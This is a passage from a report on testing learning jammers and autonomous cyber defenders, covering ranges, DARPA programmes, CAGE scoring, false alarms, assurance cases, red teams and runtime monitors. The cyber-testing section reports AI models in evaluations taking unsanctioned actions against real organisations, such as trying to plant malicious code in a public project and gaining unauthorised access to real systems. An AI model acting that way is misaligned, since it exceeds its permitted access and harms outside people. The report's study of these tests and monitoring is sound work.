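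The paper proposes a design but reports no trial of it. It acknowledges that some electronic-warfare testers would rather spend the money on better operational tests, and that promoters have oversold digital simulation in the past. About 7% of the programmes that DOT&E oversaw in 2022 had built or planned a digital twin, and none had used one for operational testing. The GAO, Congress's auditor, has since urged the Pentagon to write digital twins into its test policies.

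### Did the jamming work?

In combat, a jammer that learns has to use changes in the radar's signals to estimate whether its jamming is working. A radar tracking an aircraft usually directs frequent pulses at it, so a return to a wide search suggests that the radar has lost its target. But the radar may instead have handed the target off to another sensor, or its operators may have chosen a different aircraft.

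This evidence can be misleading. Suppose a radar returns to searching after 80% of successful jamming attempts, and also after 20% of unsuccessful ones for unrelated reasons. If half of all attempts succeed, a jammer that treats a return to searching as a success is right 80% of the time. If a technique works only one time in ten, the jammer is right only 31% of the time (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)). Most of that technique's apparent successes would be coincidences, and a system that learned from them would keep using it. An enemy who understood this could also fake the signs of success.

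In a closed-loop laboratory, testers can compare the simulated radar's actual tracking error with the jammer's own estimate of how well it worked. They can then score how well the system jams separately from how accurately it assesses its jamming. The second score deserves as much attention as the first, because a jammer that assesses its results poorly will learn the wrong behavior in service, even if it jammed well in the test.

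The same problem weakens an argument for letting such systems act alone. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, Paul Tilghman, then a DARPA programme manager, argued that a bad decision by an intelligent electronic-warfare system does little harm because the system can correct it almost immediately. This holds only if the system detects the mistake. If it wrongly registers that a missile's radar has lost the aircraft, nothing prompts it to try anything else.

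### What American ranges lack

Outdoor test ranges, like simulations, have to imitate the enemy, and their radars cannot reproduce wartime signals that nobody has recorded. Testers also have to limit what they transmit, because a foreign satellite or ship may pick up the signals and a new jamming technique loses much of its value once an opponent has studied it. Jamming can also disrupt civilian users, and DOT&E wrote in its 2024 report that American aviation rules sometimes prevent several ranges from jamming GPS frequently or at the same time.

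Public information about these shortages has varied from year to year. In the fiscal year 2021 edition of *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E judged most of the Pentagon's open-air ranges and laboratories outdated and warned that cognitive systems would create further difficulties. It put the details of the electronic-warfare shortfalls in an edition that it did not release to the public.

The 2024 edition was much more specific, reporting that most radar emulators on ranges and in laboratories reproduced only a threat's transmissions. They lacked the processing behind those signals, including the logic that protects a radar from jamming. Most emulators were therefore open-loop, meaning they did not react to what the system under test did. DOT&E wrote that this "critically affects" its ability to test electronic attack adequately.

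Ranges had too few transmitters to reproduce the crowded signals of a modern battlefield, and no American range had enough stand-ins for an advanced opponent's jammers. Ranges also lacked equipment to record all the signals in a test, so when a system did badly, testers often could not establish why. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. The Navy had no validated models of the foreign radars that locate ships before a missile attack.

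The newest edition, for fiscal year 2025, repeats the need for more transmitters and better recording. It again reports two validated models for the ship programmes, and says that opponents develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can build good models of them. It omits the passage about open-loop emulators but does not say that the problem has been resolved.

Another section of the same annual report shows signs of progress. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, a joint group of testers and intelligence analysts finished more than 50 detailed closed-loop threat models in fiscal year 2025. The office also delivered 21 emulators of two types to test sites. One type is the Laboratory Intelligence Validated Emulator, so the deliveries may help laboratories more than open-air ranges. Testing one learning system against another would require AI-driven threat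 models, which the group was still developing.

The group also studied 38 AI-enabled electronic-warfare projects and wrote 19 reports on subjects such as threat models, test methods and measures of performance. It sent the collected results to testers and intelligence agencies. The public account lists the subjects but not the findings, so readers can't tell from it how well any system performed.

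More equipment will not help much without people to use it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that DOT&E had lost nearly 100 civilian posts since May 2025 and that some remaining staff were overseeing programmes outside their expertise.

### DARPA's two programmes

The best-documented attempts to test learning jammers are two related DARPA programmes from the 2010s. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), whose design the first section described, was meant to counter unfamiliar radars, and Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) was meant to counter radio communications.

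Two DARPA budget documents, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) and its 2017 edition, describe ARC's progress. Together they list about $91 million in funding over five fiscal years, some of which DARPA had only requested when it published them.

| Fiscal year | Funding | Testing | Status in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $19.2 million | Offline analysis of unfamiliar radar signals; methods for closed-loop tests | done |
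| 2015 | $28.0 million | Preparation for complete tests with hardware in the loop | planned |
| 2016 | $20.5 million | Real-time prototypes against unfamiliar signals, with hardware in the loop | done |
| 2017 | $19.5 million | Search for suitable ranges; preparation for flights | planned |
| 2018 | $4.2 million | Static and open-air tests against advanced radar signals | planned |

The contractor BAE Systems ran thousands of laboratory tests against radar simulators in the second phase, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW)* (2016). The company said in *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) that its system had countered advanced threats in closed loop and would next face the most advanced radars in the American inventory. The number of tests is hard to interpret without knowing how many different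 radars they covered and how often the system failed. American radars are real equipment that can respond to jamming, but they are an imperfect substitute for foreign ones.

BLADE had flown by June 2016. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) describes flights in which a small Piper Navajo aircraft carried a Raytheon jammer running the learning software. The manufacturer announced in RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016) that the system detected, characterised and countered advanced communications threats in "minutes, not months". That figure refers to how quickly the system adapts rather than how quickly it reacts. Like ARC, BLADE had to estimate its success from changes in the enemy's transmissions.

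These accounts show that both systems worked at least sometimes under test, ARC in the laboratory and BLADE in flight. They come from the agency that paid for the work and the companies that sold it, and none gives a success rate, a count of failures or the accuracy of the systems' own judgments about their jamming. Tilghman confirmed that testing had moved outside the laboratory but declined to discuss the techniques because the subject was sensitive. DARPA's *BLADE* now lists that programme as complete, without giving results. The documents describe plans for ARC's open-air trials but report no outcome.

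More recent open-air results exist for the Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, a pod the Navy is introducing to replace the ALQ-99. FlightGlobal quotes DOT&E's finding for fiscal year 2025 that the new jammer did as well as the old one, and sometimes better, against the threats on the ranges. The office still judged it unsuitable for operations, mainly because it was unreliable. The comparison shows whether the new jammer is better against threats the ranges can imitate, but gives little indication of how a learning system would respond to a radar it had never encountered.

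## How are autonomous cyber systems tested?

Testers of cyber systems have an easier start than testers of jammers, who have to imitate enemy radars they may never have seen. Cyber testers can install the same operating systems, mail servers and firewalls that a real network uses, and a copy of a program behaves like the original. They have more trouble copying the network's settings, its links to other networks and the people who work on it.

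These gaps cause different problems for defence and attack. A defensive program protects a network that its owner can inspect, so the main risk is that it disrupts the owner's work. An offensive program enters a network that the attacker knows only partly, and its effects may spread beyond that network.

### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a closed network that imitates real ones, so that testers can try out cyber tools without letting them escape. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues used Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, to test automatic defenders for *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026).

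Scripts first turn a written description of the network into virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run real software. Simulated employees send emails and open files on a schedule. An automated tool attacks the network, and monitoring software sends alerts to the defender. The attack tool keeps its own log, so testers can check afterwards which machines it really took over. The testers then restore every machine from a saved snapshot so that the next trial starts from the same state.

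*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that experts have traditionally scripted a range's networks, services and attacks by hand. This makes ranges slow and expensive to build. Even a costly range only approximates its target, and one unknown setting or software version can determine whether a program works, does nothing or crashes the machine. An accurate copy soon goes out of date because administrators install updates and add machines every day. The real network also connects to suppliers, customers and other offices that the range does not include.

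### Testing offensive programs

The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) requires testers to use offensive cyber capabilities against targets that represent the class of enemy system those capabilities must defeat. Testers must measure the effect on both the target system and the enemy's mission, and evaluate collateral damage where it applies. The manual predates the Pentagon's 2026 instruction on testing cyber capabilities.

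If the intelligence about the target is good, testers can use a cyber range to find out whether a program reaches the target and has the intended effect. A range is less useful for finding collateral damage, because testers can only observe damage to systems that someone thought to include.

NotPetya, a destructive program released in June 2017, shows how much a test range could leave out. It struck mainly in Ukraine, where it disrupted banks, government offices and radiation monitoring at Chernobyl. Within hours it also reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

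Outsiders do not know whether NotPetya's developers tested it, or whether they cared how far it spread. If they had tested it on a simulated network that copied only Ukrainian offices, the test would probably have looked successful. NotPetya did not learn or plan, so it is evidence of uncontrolled spread rather than of bad decisions by an autonomous system.

Testers can partly compensate by deliberately building errors into the range, such as changed software versions, missing machines or an unexpected connection, and checking whether the program stays within its limits. They can only include errors they think of. The method is especially useful for programs that choose their own route through a network. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) explains that developers train such programs in simulation because training on working systems is unsafe, and that the real target is only partly known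 when they move the program to it.

A test can also cause harm outside the range. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a cyber exercise 122 times in July 2026 with several AI models as attackers, according to its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. The institute found no resulting harm. Nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself, so staff discovered the activity through general security monitoring.

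The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. These were commercial models under unusual conditions, so the incidents don't show how often a military program would do the same. As the incidents illustrate, connecting a test range to the internet makes tests more realistic but gives the program a way out. The institute now plans to control network access more finely and to use monitoring that can block actions during a test.

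### Training a defender in a simulator

Defensive systems that learn need far more trials than a cyber range can run, so researchers usually train them in a simulator. The best-known is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. Its simulation mode represents each computer only as a record of facts, such as whether an attacker controls it. Its emulation mode uses virtual machines, but *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) describes it as closed source.

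Training uses reinforcement learning. At each step, the defender receives alerts and chooses an action, such as analysing a computer, removing malware or restoring the machine from a clean copy. A simulated attacker and simulated users then act, and the simulator subtracts points for damage and disruption. Over many trials, the training program adjusts the defender to make choices that lose fewer points.

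CybORG is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests run by defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In an early contest, the winning defender faced three simulated attackers, one of which did nothing. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the defender's worst average score, over 1,000 trials of 100 steps, was −8.09. The score drops by 10 points for every step in which the most important server is lost, so this defender almost never lost it.

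Such scores depend on the simulator being correct. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that several of the defender's actions did not work as intended in the simulator for the second challenge. A defender trained there may have learned to avoid a useful action because of a bug.

The fourth challenge, held in 2024, is harder. Five cooperating defenders each protect part of a company network for 500 steps, and the layout changes from trial to trial. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues designed it to test how well groups of learning agents defend a network (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*). Yet the best learned entry finished fifth, behind entries that relied on hand-written rules, according to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025).

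### What the CAGE 4 score counts

KEEP, the fifth-placed defender, scored −193.68, while the winner scored −113.81. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reproduced KEEP's score and then examined how the simulator produced it.

Restoring a computer takes five steps in the simulator. If a defender receives another order while it is still busy, the simulator discards the order without an error message. If the discarded order was a restore, the simulator still deducts a point, a penalty that the published scoring tables do not list. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues added a rule to KEEP that used each machine's true state to order the compromised ones restored. One version of the rule sent orders continually, while another waited until a defender was free. In all 100 trials, the two versions did exactly the same things to the network, but their average scores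 differed by 327 points.

The score also doesn't show how many of KEEP's repairs were unnecessary. Only 45.6% of its restores hit a machine that an attacker controlled, and the rest wiped healthy computers. This is still much better than choosing at random, since about 19% of the machines it could restore were compromised at any given time. The simulator deducts one point each time KEEP wipes a healthy computer, but on a military network the harm would depend on what the computer was doing.

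Small differences in rank mean little. Only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the contest, while repeating KEEP's 100-trial evaluation with different random choices gives an average with a standard error of about 6.3 points. A harsher simulated attacker increased KEEP's losses about sixfold.

A retrained defender needs its own test, because retraining can change its score even more than the random choices in a test do. Rice and colleagues fixed some faults in KEEP's training program and trained it again from three random starting points. The three defenders scored about −190, −219 and −317. Two were still improving when the computing budget ran out, so some of the spread may reflect how fast each one learned.

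### From the simulator to realistic networks

A defender trained in a simulator can learn to exploit regularities that real networks lack. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) gives the example of a simulator without ordinary users, where a defender may learn to stop attacks by methods that would also stop everyone's work. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites transfer experiments in which success fell as low as 66% when defenders moved from simulation to an emulated network.

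The Swedish experiment measured the harm done by both the attacker and the defender. Nyberg and colleagues trained defenders in a simulator and moved them, without further training, to a range with 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours in each trial. Every 30 seconds the defender checked for new alerts and could shut down a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait.

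An outside party had rated how much each machine's secrecy, integrity and availability mattered. The defender lost points for every step in which the attacker controlled a machine, and also for every step in which its own actions kept a machine out of use. The researchers ran 134 trials with four automatic defenders, plus a small comparison with five people who had experience of analysing logs. One version of the attacker headed directly for a payroll machine, while the other explored more widely. These are the average costs when simulated employees were at work, so lower is better:

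| Defender | Direct attacker: total cost | Part caused by the defender | Exploring attacker: total cost | Part caused by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 9,525 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 10,107 |
| Learned from error-free alerts | 13,205 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 12,456 |
| Learned with 1% alert errors | 5,812 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,956 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,069 |

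Every automatic defender that took action against the direct attacker did more harm than it prevented. The best of them had trained with some false and missing alerts, and it acted less often than the other learned defender. Against the exploring attacker, it did better than doing nothing. People did about as well as doing nothing against the direct attacker, and far better than every automatic system against the exploring attacker.

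The ranking depends on how much weight testers give to disruption. By the table's figures, damage from the direct attacker would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the best learned defender to beat doing nothing. The human comparison is also small, with three people against the direct attacker and two against the other. The people had time to think, because the attacker needed about two hours to reach its goals. The fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds to reach a second machine, and could have done so between two of the Swedish defenders' checks. So the experiment tests the quality of decisions, but not performance against the fast attacks for which automation is most attractive.

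### The cost of false alarms

False alarms explain much of the automatic defenders' poor performance. When the base rate (the share of machines that are actually compromised) is low, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

Let b be the base rate, d the probability of an alarm on a compromised machine, and f the probability of an alarm on a healthy one. The share of alarms that are correct is:

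P = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a network has 10,000 machines, 10 of them compromised, and the detector catches 95% of compromised machines. Suppose also that the false-alarm rate f is 3.3%. This figure comes from the Swedish range, where each type of attack alert appeared in an average of 3.3% of time steps when simulated employees were working and no attacker was present. It is a rate per time step rather than per machine, but it gives a realistic order of magnitude.

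One check of the whole network then produces 9.5 correct alarms on average and about 330 false ones, so only 2.8% of alarms are correct. A human analyst could investigate before acting, but a program that isolates every machine with an alarm would cut off about 35 healthy machines for each compromised one.

Isolating the machine might still be worthwhile. Let P be the probability that it is compromised, L the harm prevented by isolating a compromised machine, and C the harm done by isolating a healthy one. Isolation does more good than harm when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × C, which here requires L to be at least 35 times C. An office computer with a spare beside it may meet that condition during a fast attack, but a computer that a ship needs for air defence probably would not.

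Frequent checks produce more false alarms, so an error rate that sounds excellent for one decision can be unacceptable for a system that makes thousands. Suppose engineers reduce the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand checks, and the defender checks every machine every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. If the checks are independent, a healthy machine has only a 5.6% chance (0.999^2,880) of getting through a day without a false alarm. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, for example on machines where an administrator is working, so fewer machines would have one on a given day.

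A defender could wait for a second signal before acting. If both signals have the error rates in the first example and their errors are independent, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 2.8% to about 45%, while detection falls from 95% to 90%. But the errors often share a cause, since one administrator's remote login can trigger several detectors. Testers therefore need to run the defender during ordinary work, including maintenance, with no attacker present.

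### The American and British programmes

In Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, paid one group of companies, led by the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, to build defensive programs, and paid the defence company QinetiQ to evaluate them separately. QinetiQ describes a demonstration on a simulated military communications network with two types of attacker and a range of users. Evaluators judged each defensive program by how far the users could still complete their missions. They compared how the network performed without attack or defence, how it performed under attack, how well the program restored it, and how much harm the program did when there was no attack.

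The evaluators then moved the best defender from the simulator to a more realistic environment. They found that the two environments were set up differently, and concluded that more varied training could make defenders more robust. The company's public account gives no scores, so outsiders can judge the method but not how well the defenders performed.

The programme's stated aims also seem to have become more modest. Frazer-Nash's 2023 newsletter, *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, mentioned an aspiration to "Full Auto" defence, while the 2025 edition said that several concepts were ready to support human defenders. The difference may reflect what was ready first rather than a change of goal.

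The American counterpart is CASTLE (Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments). DARPA's *CASTLE* describes a toolkit that creates realistic networks and trains defenders on them against patient, skilled intruders. DARPA also wants to release data sets so that others can compare their defences. MeriTalk's *DARPA Seeks to Harness AI for Automated Cyber Assessments* reported that the programme would last four years. One of its projects, the University of Virginia's *RAMPART*, has funding until August 2027.

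Results so far are fragmentary. According to a progress report on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers, a team used a CASTLE test network at Vanderbilt University to show differences between that network and the CybORG simulator. The team was working on software that detects when a defender faces conditions unlike those in its training.

### DARPA's two contests

DARPA has also tested autonomous cyber systems in public competitions, although these involved flaws in software rather than intruders on a network. In the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven systems competed on an isolated network, using custom software that none of them had analysed before. They had to find flaws, prove that opponents' software was vulnerable and repair their own. Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won $2 million, according to Jamf's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*.

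The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software written in C and Java. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a final in which seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports these combined results:

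| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Repairs supplied for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a repair | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | about $152 |

DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists' systems found another 83 flaws after the contest, in a follow-up that ended in March 2026.

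The contest clearly showed that machines can find and fix flaws, but it provides less evidence about whether people should let them install the fixes unsupervised. Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler repair tools on the same flaws, both using a language model from early 2025, and had two people review every repair that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 20 of one tool's 53 repairs and 26 of the other's 57. Some of the rejected repairs hid a crash without removing its cause, while others changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover.

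The finalists' accuracy varied widely. About 84% of the winning team's repairs were correct, but only 23% of another team's were. The scoring rules penalized errors only lightly, to encourage experiments, so a team that was right half the time lost about 6% of its points on a task. The systems that finished second and third also both stopped working before the end.

Nobody depended on the software in the contest, so a bad repair lowered a system's score but never disrupted a hospital or a headquarters. The systems also did not have to decide whether to disconnect a machine that someone was using. A high score is therefore little help in predicting the harm a wrong automatic response could do on a live network.

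### Current language models as defenders

Developers increasingly build defenders around general-purpose language models, which can read unfamiliar logs without special training. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) tested them in CAGE 4 alongside learned defenders, but Rice and colleagues note that the comparison covered only two trials against each of five attackers. In the AICA Challenge, another contest for autonomous defenders, only one team's machine-learning agent met the requirements and performed about as well as the organisers' rule-based agent. The team's agent used language models to make decisions but relied on the rule-based agent's code to map the network.

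A good result on one range may not carry over to another. *ARENA* (2026) proposes varying the attacker, the network, the defender's software and the scoring separately, so testers can tell which change caused a failure. For example, a defender may analyze an attack correctly but fail because the new network labels its alerts differently.

Most published tests of recent models measure related skills, such as finding vulnerabilities in code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that general-purpose models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of secure code samples as vulnerable, compared with 9.7% for a specialised model. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, and errors in reading code may not predict errors in judging live alerts.

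British officials tried newer models on working government software in 2026. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine organisations, for £13,000 in model fees. Some were serious flaws that nobody had known about, while existing safeguards covered some of the rest. The models produced findings much faster than people could check them, and each repair still had to go through the normal process. In one team, a person checked every line and decided what to pass on.

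## What can build confidence when not everything can be tested?

Officials who approve a jammer or a network defender have to decide with incomplete evidence. They can still ask for a clear argument about what the evidence supports, better-chosen tests, hard limits on what the system can do, mathematical proof of a few properties, and more testing once the system is in service.

### Assurance cases

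An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Tate applied the idea to cognitive electronic warfare in a 2020 briefing for IDA. The briefing follows an international standard that requires a case to have a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and a list of assumptions. Test results alone are not enough, since someone has to explain why they support the claim.

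A small example shows how this works. American doctrine lists distress channels that friendly forces must never deliberately jam, so a jammer's case might include the claim that on approved missions it will not transmit on a protected frequency. Engineers could break that into four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The jammer holds the current list of protected frequencies | Comparison with the commander's list before each flight | The list changes during the flight |
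| A checking program refuses every command to transmit on a listed frequency | Proof of the program's logic; bench test of every listed frequency | The frequency changes between the check and the transmission |
| No command reaches the transmitter without this check | Inspection of the design; attempts to get around it | A maintenance mode skips the check |
| The transmitter emits only what the software commands | Measurements in an anechoic chamber | The amplifier adds unwanted signals at multiples of the commanded frequency |

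The last row is easy to overlook. A jammer commanded to transmit at 81 MHz may also emit a weaker signal at three times that frequency, 243 MHz, which is the distress frequency for military aircraft. The checking program would approve the command, but the top-level claim would still be false. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook calls such objections "defeaters" and recommends that developers look for them and record their answers. Here, the answer might be a filter after the amplifier.

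Tate's process has six steps, shown here with the same example:

1. Guess how people and the system will divide the work. The crew might set the area and hours of jamming, while the jammer picks the signals.
2. Write requirements that testers can check, such as a maximum power on listed frequencies.
3. Define acceptable behaviour, including inside the software. For instance, the log must show a check before every transmission.
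4. Outline the argument and the evidence it needs, as in the table.
5. Work out which measurements would supply that evidence, then which instruments and facilities could make them. The fourth sub-claim needs a receiver that covers the multiples as well as the jammer's own band.
6. Collect the evidence and revise the earlier steps.

Engineers have to start early, because it is hard to add a log or a measuring point to finished hardware. The case also has to cover every input through which the system could go wrong, whether the cause is an enemy, the weather or a friendly unit. For a cognitive jammer, these inputs include its sensors, stored data, training data and rules. An enemy who altered the list of protected frequencies would make the first sub-claim false without changing the checking program.

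Reviewers cannot easily tell how confident to be in the finished case. If they are 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims and their doubts are independent, they should be only 81% sure of the whole (0.95^4). Depending on how the doubts overlap, the right figure could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. Large cases also take a lot of work, and Tate reports that organisations usually keep the cases for safety, cybersecurity and reliability separate, so conflicts between them can go unnoticed. For example, switching the jammer off easily satisfies the claim about distress channels but weakens any claim that the jammer protects its aircraft.

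An assurance case also cannot supply missing evidence. Most of the evidence that a jammer works against radars it has never encountered would come from simulated radars that nobody can compare with the real ones. A good case shows that gap clearly to the official who has to sign off.

### Designed experiments and adaptive search

In a designed experiment, testers change several conditions at once in a planned pattern. Suppose six factors might affect a jammer, each with a high and a low setting. Testing every combination takes 64 runs, but a standard design needs only 16. Each factor is high in eight of those runs and low in the other eight, so the difference between the two average results estimates its effect. With fewer runs, however, testers cannot distinguish some combined effects of two factors from one another. The Department of Defense recommends testing in stages, so that testers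 can use early results to choose later runs.

Tate warns that testers of cognitive systems may not know which factors matter. Such systems can also change their behaviour abruptly between settings, so testers have reason to add an adaptive search for where this happens.

For example, a jammer might respond correctly to pulses 400 microseconds apart and wrongly to pulses 800 microseconds apart. If testers try the midpoint and keep halving the interval that contains the change, nine tests locate it to within a microsecond. Testing at every microsecond would take about 400. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, searches in a similar way across many factors at once. It runs simulations, builds a statistical model of how the system performs, finds regions where the results change steeply, and concentrates further tests there.

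Such a search can miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by successes, and it depends on the simulation being realistic. Testers also can't read a failure rate directly from its results. If 30% of the runs fail, that mainly shows that the tool was effective at finding scenarios that cause failures.

Developers can distort results by tuning a system to the test. Porter and colleagues recommend telling them what the mission requires but not the exact scoring formulas, using several measures for each task, and keeping test sites out of the training data.

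### Red teams

A red team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. It can combine deceptive signals, damaged sensors and unusual tactics in ways a test plan may not include. The amount of time the team has matters a great deal, as Porter and colleagues show with OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2. In 2018 the program started well against professional players, but within a single game they learned its habits and found a strategy that beat it consistently. A retrained version defeated the world champions 2–0 the next year. OpenAI then let other players compete against it for a few days, and some of them also learned to beat it consistently.

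A short contest against excellent opponents missed weaknesses that others later found through repeated play. A jammer that survives an afternoon of attacks may do worse against a team that can study its responses for a month. Giving the team longer access costs more, and the Department of Defense cautions that a red team still works from assumptions about the enemy. An unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of safety unless the team was skilled, well informed and free to choose its methods.

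Retraining a neural network to resist a deceptive signal the team has found may make it worse at its main task, so each repair needs its own tests. Porter and colleagues suggest putting some of the defence in a separate program that detects deceptive inputs. Engineers could then update the detector without changing the behaviour they have already tested, although an enemy can learn to deceive the detector too.

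### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked program that watches a complex one and blocks or replaces actions outside set limits. In an arrangement called Simplex, a complex controller runs the system most of the time. The monitor checks the system's state against a safety rule and switches control to a simple, trusted fallback when the system is at risk of breaking that rule. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

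*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic collision-avoidance system saved an F-16 in May 2016. The student pilot, who was the "complex controller" in this case, passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

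A monitor like this does not depend on how the controller reaches its decisions, so engineers need not verify the monitor again each time the controller changes. That is attractive for a jammer whose software changes every week. The Department of Defense is willing to accept weaker evidence about the autonomous software if a validated monitor is on board. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes clear that the monitor restricts what a learning controller may do but does not verify the controller itself. Hobbs and colleagues likewise don't regard a monitor as a substitute for some confidence in the controller.

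A monitor has to act while the fallback can still help. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that obey the rule now from the smaller set in which the system can keep obeying it. For a jammer's own transmissions, the two sets are nearly the same, because the signal stops almost as soon as the transmitter does. Cyber actions can be harder to undo. If a defensive program has wiped a computer, switching to a fallback does not bring back lost data, and an offensive program that has copied itself onto an outside network may be beyond the monitor's control. Monitors for such programs therefore need to check actions before they happen.

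### Can the monitor keep up?

Few published figures show how long it takes to check transmissions against rules. *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri, 2026) describes a civilian prototype that calculates interference at protected receivers and suspends the transmitters that cause too much. Once a violation existed, detecting it and choosing a response took about 0.028 milliseconds with one operator and 1.682 milliseconds with 500. These are software benchmarks on a simplified model, so they give only a rough idea of how fast a military monitor could work.

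The faster figure is much shorter than the millisecond between pulses of the simulated radar in the first section, but more than nine times as long as the three-microsecond sub-pulses within which that radar could change frequency. The slower figure is longer than the gap between pulses.

Engineers can get around this by doing the slow reasoning in advance. *Dynamic Spectrum Access* describes a rule-checking program for adaptive radios that can answer a request with "yes", "no", or "yes with constraints", such as a limit on power or duration. A jammer's monitor could use the third answer to approve a set of frequencies, directions and powers for the next few minutes. A simple circuit would then compare each command with those limits. At 100 million steps a second, a ten-step comparison takes a tenth of a microsecond.

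This works for limits on what the jammer transmits, but the monitor cannot check in a microsecond whether the jamming will protect the aircraft, because that depends on how the enemy radar reacts. Network defenders have more time. Those in the Swedish experiment acted at most once every 30 seconds, so a monitor could examine each proposed action thoroughly. The harder problem for network defense is deciding what to do instead when the monitor rejects an action.

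### What is a safe fallback?

The F-16 had a good fallback because climbing with the wings level is nearly always safer than continuing to dive toward the ground. A jammer has no equally safe fallback. If it stops transmitting, it no longer interferes with friendly radios or attracts missiles that home in on jamming, but a radar may resume tracking the aircraft. It could switch to a fixed response from its threat library. Testers know these responses well, but they may not work against the unfamiliar radar that made the cognitive system necessary. It could also use barrage jamming, which needs little information about the radar but affects a larger number of friendly users.

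The best fallback depends on the mission. Silence may suit a peacetime patrol near civilian airports, while an aircraft with a missile approaching probably needs the library response. Commanders would have to set the fallback before the flight, since nobody could choose it in the time available.

The Swedish results show why a network defender's obvious fallbacks, doing nothing or alerting an analyst, are not always safe. Against the attacker that headed straight for its target, doing nothing worked better than any automatic defence, so a monitor that blocked every defensive action would have helped. Against the exploring attacker, the best automatic defender did better than doing nothing, so the same monitor would have done harm. A better rule might let the program isolate office computers freely but require a person's approval for a list of essential machines, although this would give an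 intruder on one of those machines more time.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in civilian systems. Existing monitors mostly prevent immediate dangers such as collisions, and do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission afterwards. In the same way, a jammer could stay within every frequency limit and still use up its power before the most dangerous part of a flight.

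The fallback's design also affects how useful the advanced controller can be. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that a Simplex system can use its advanced controller only where engineers have shown that the fallback can recover. A cautious analysis therefore gives the advanced controller little room to operate. Monitors that continually correct commands can have a different fault, switching rapidly back and forth near a limit.

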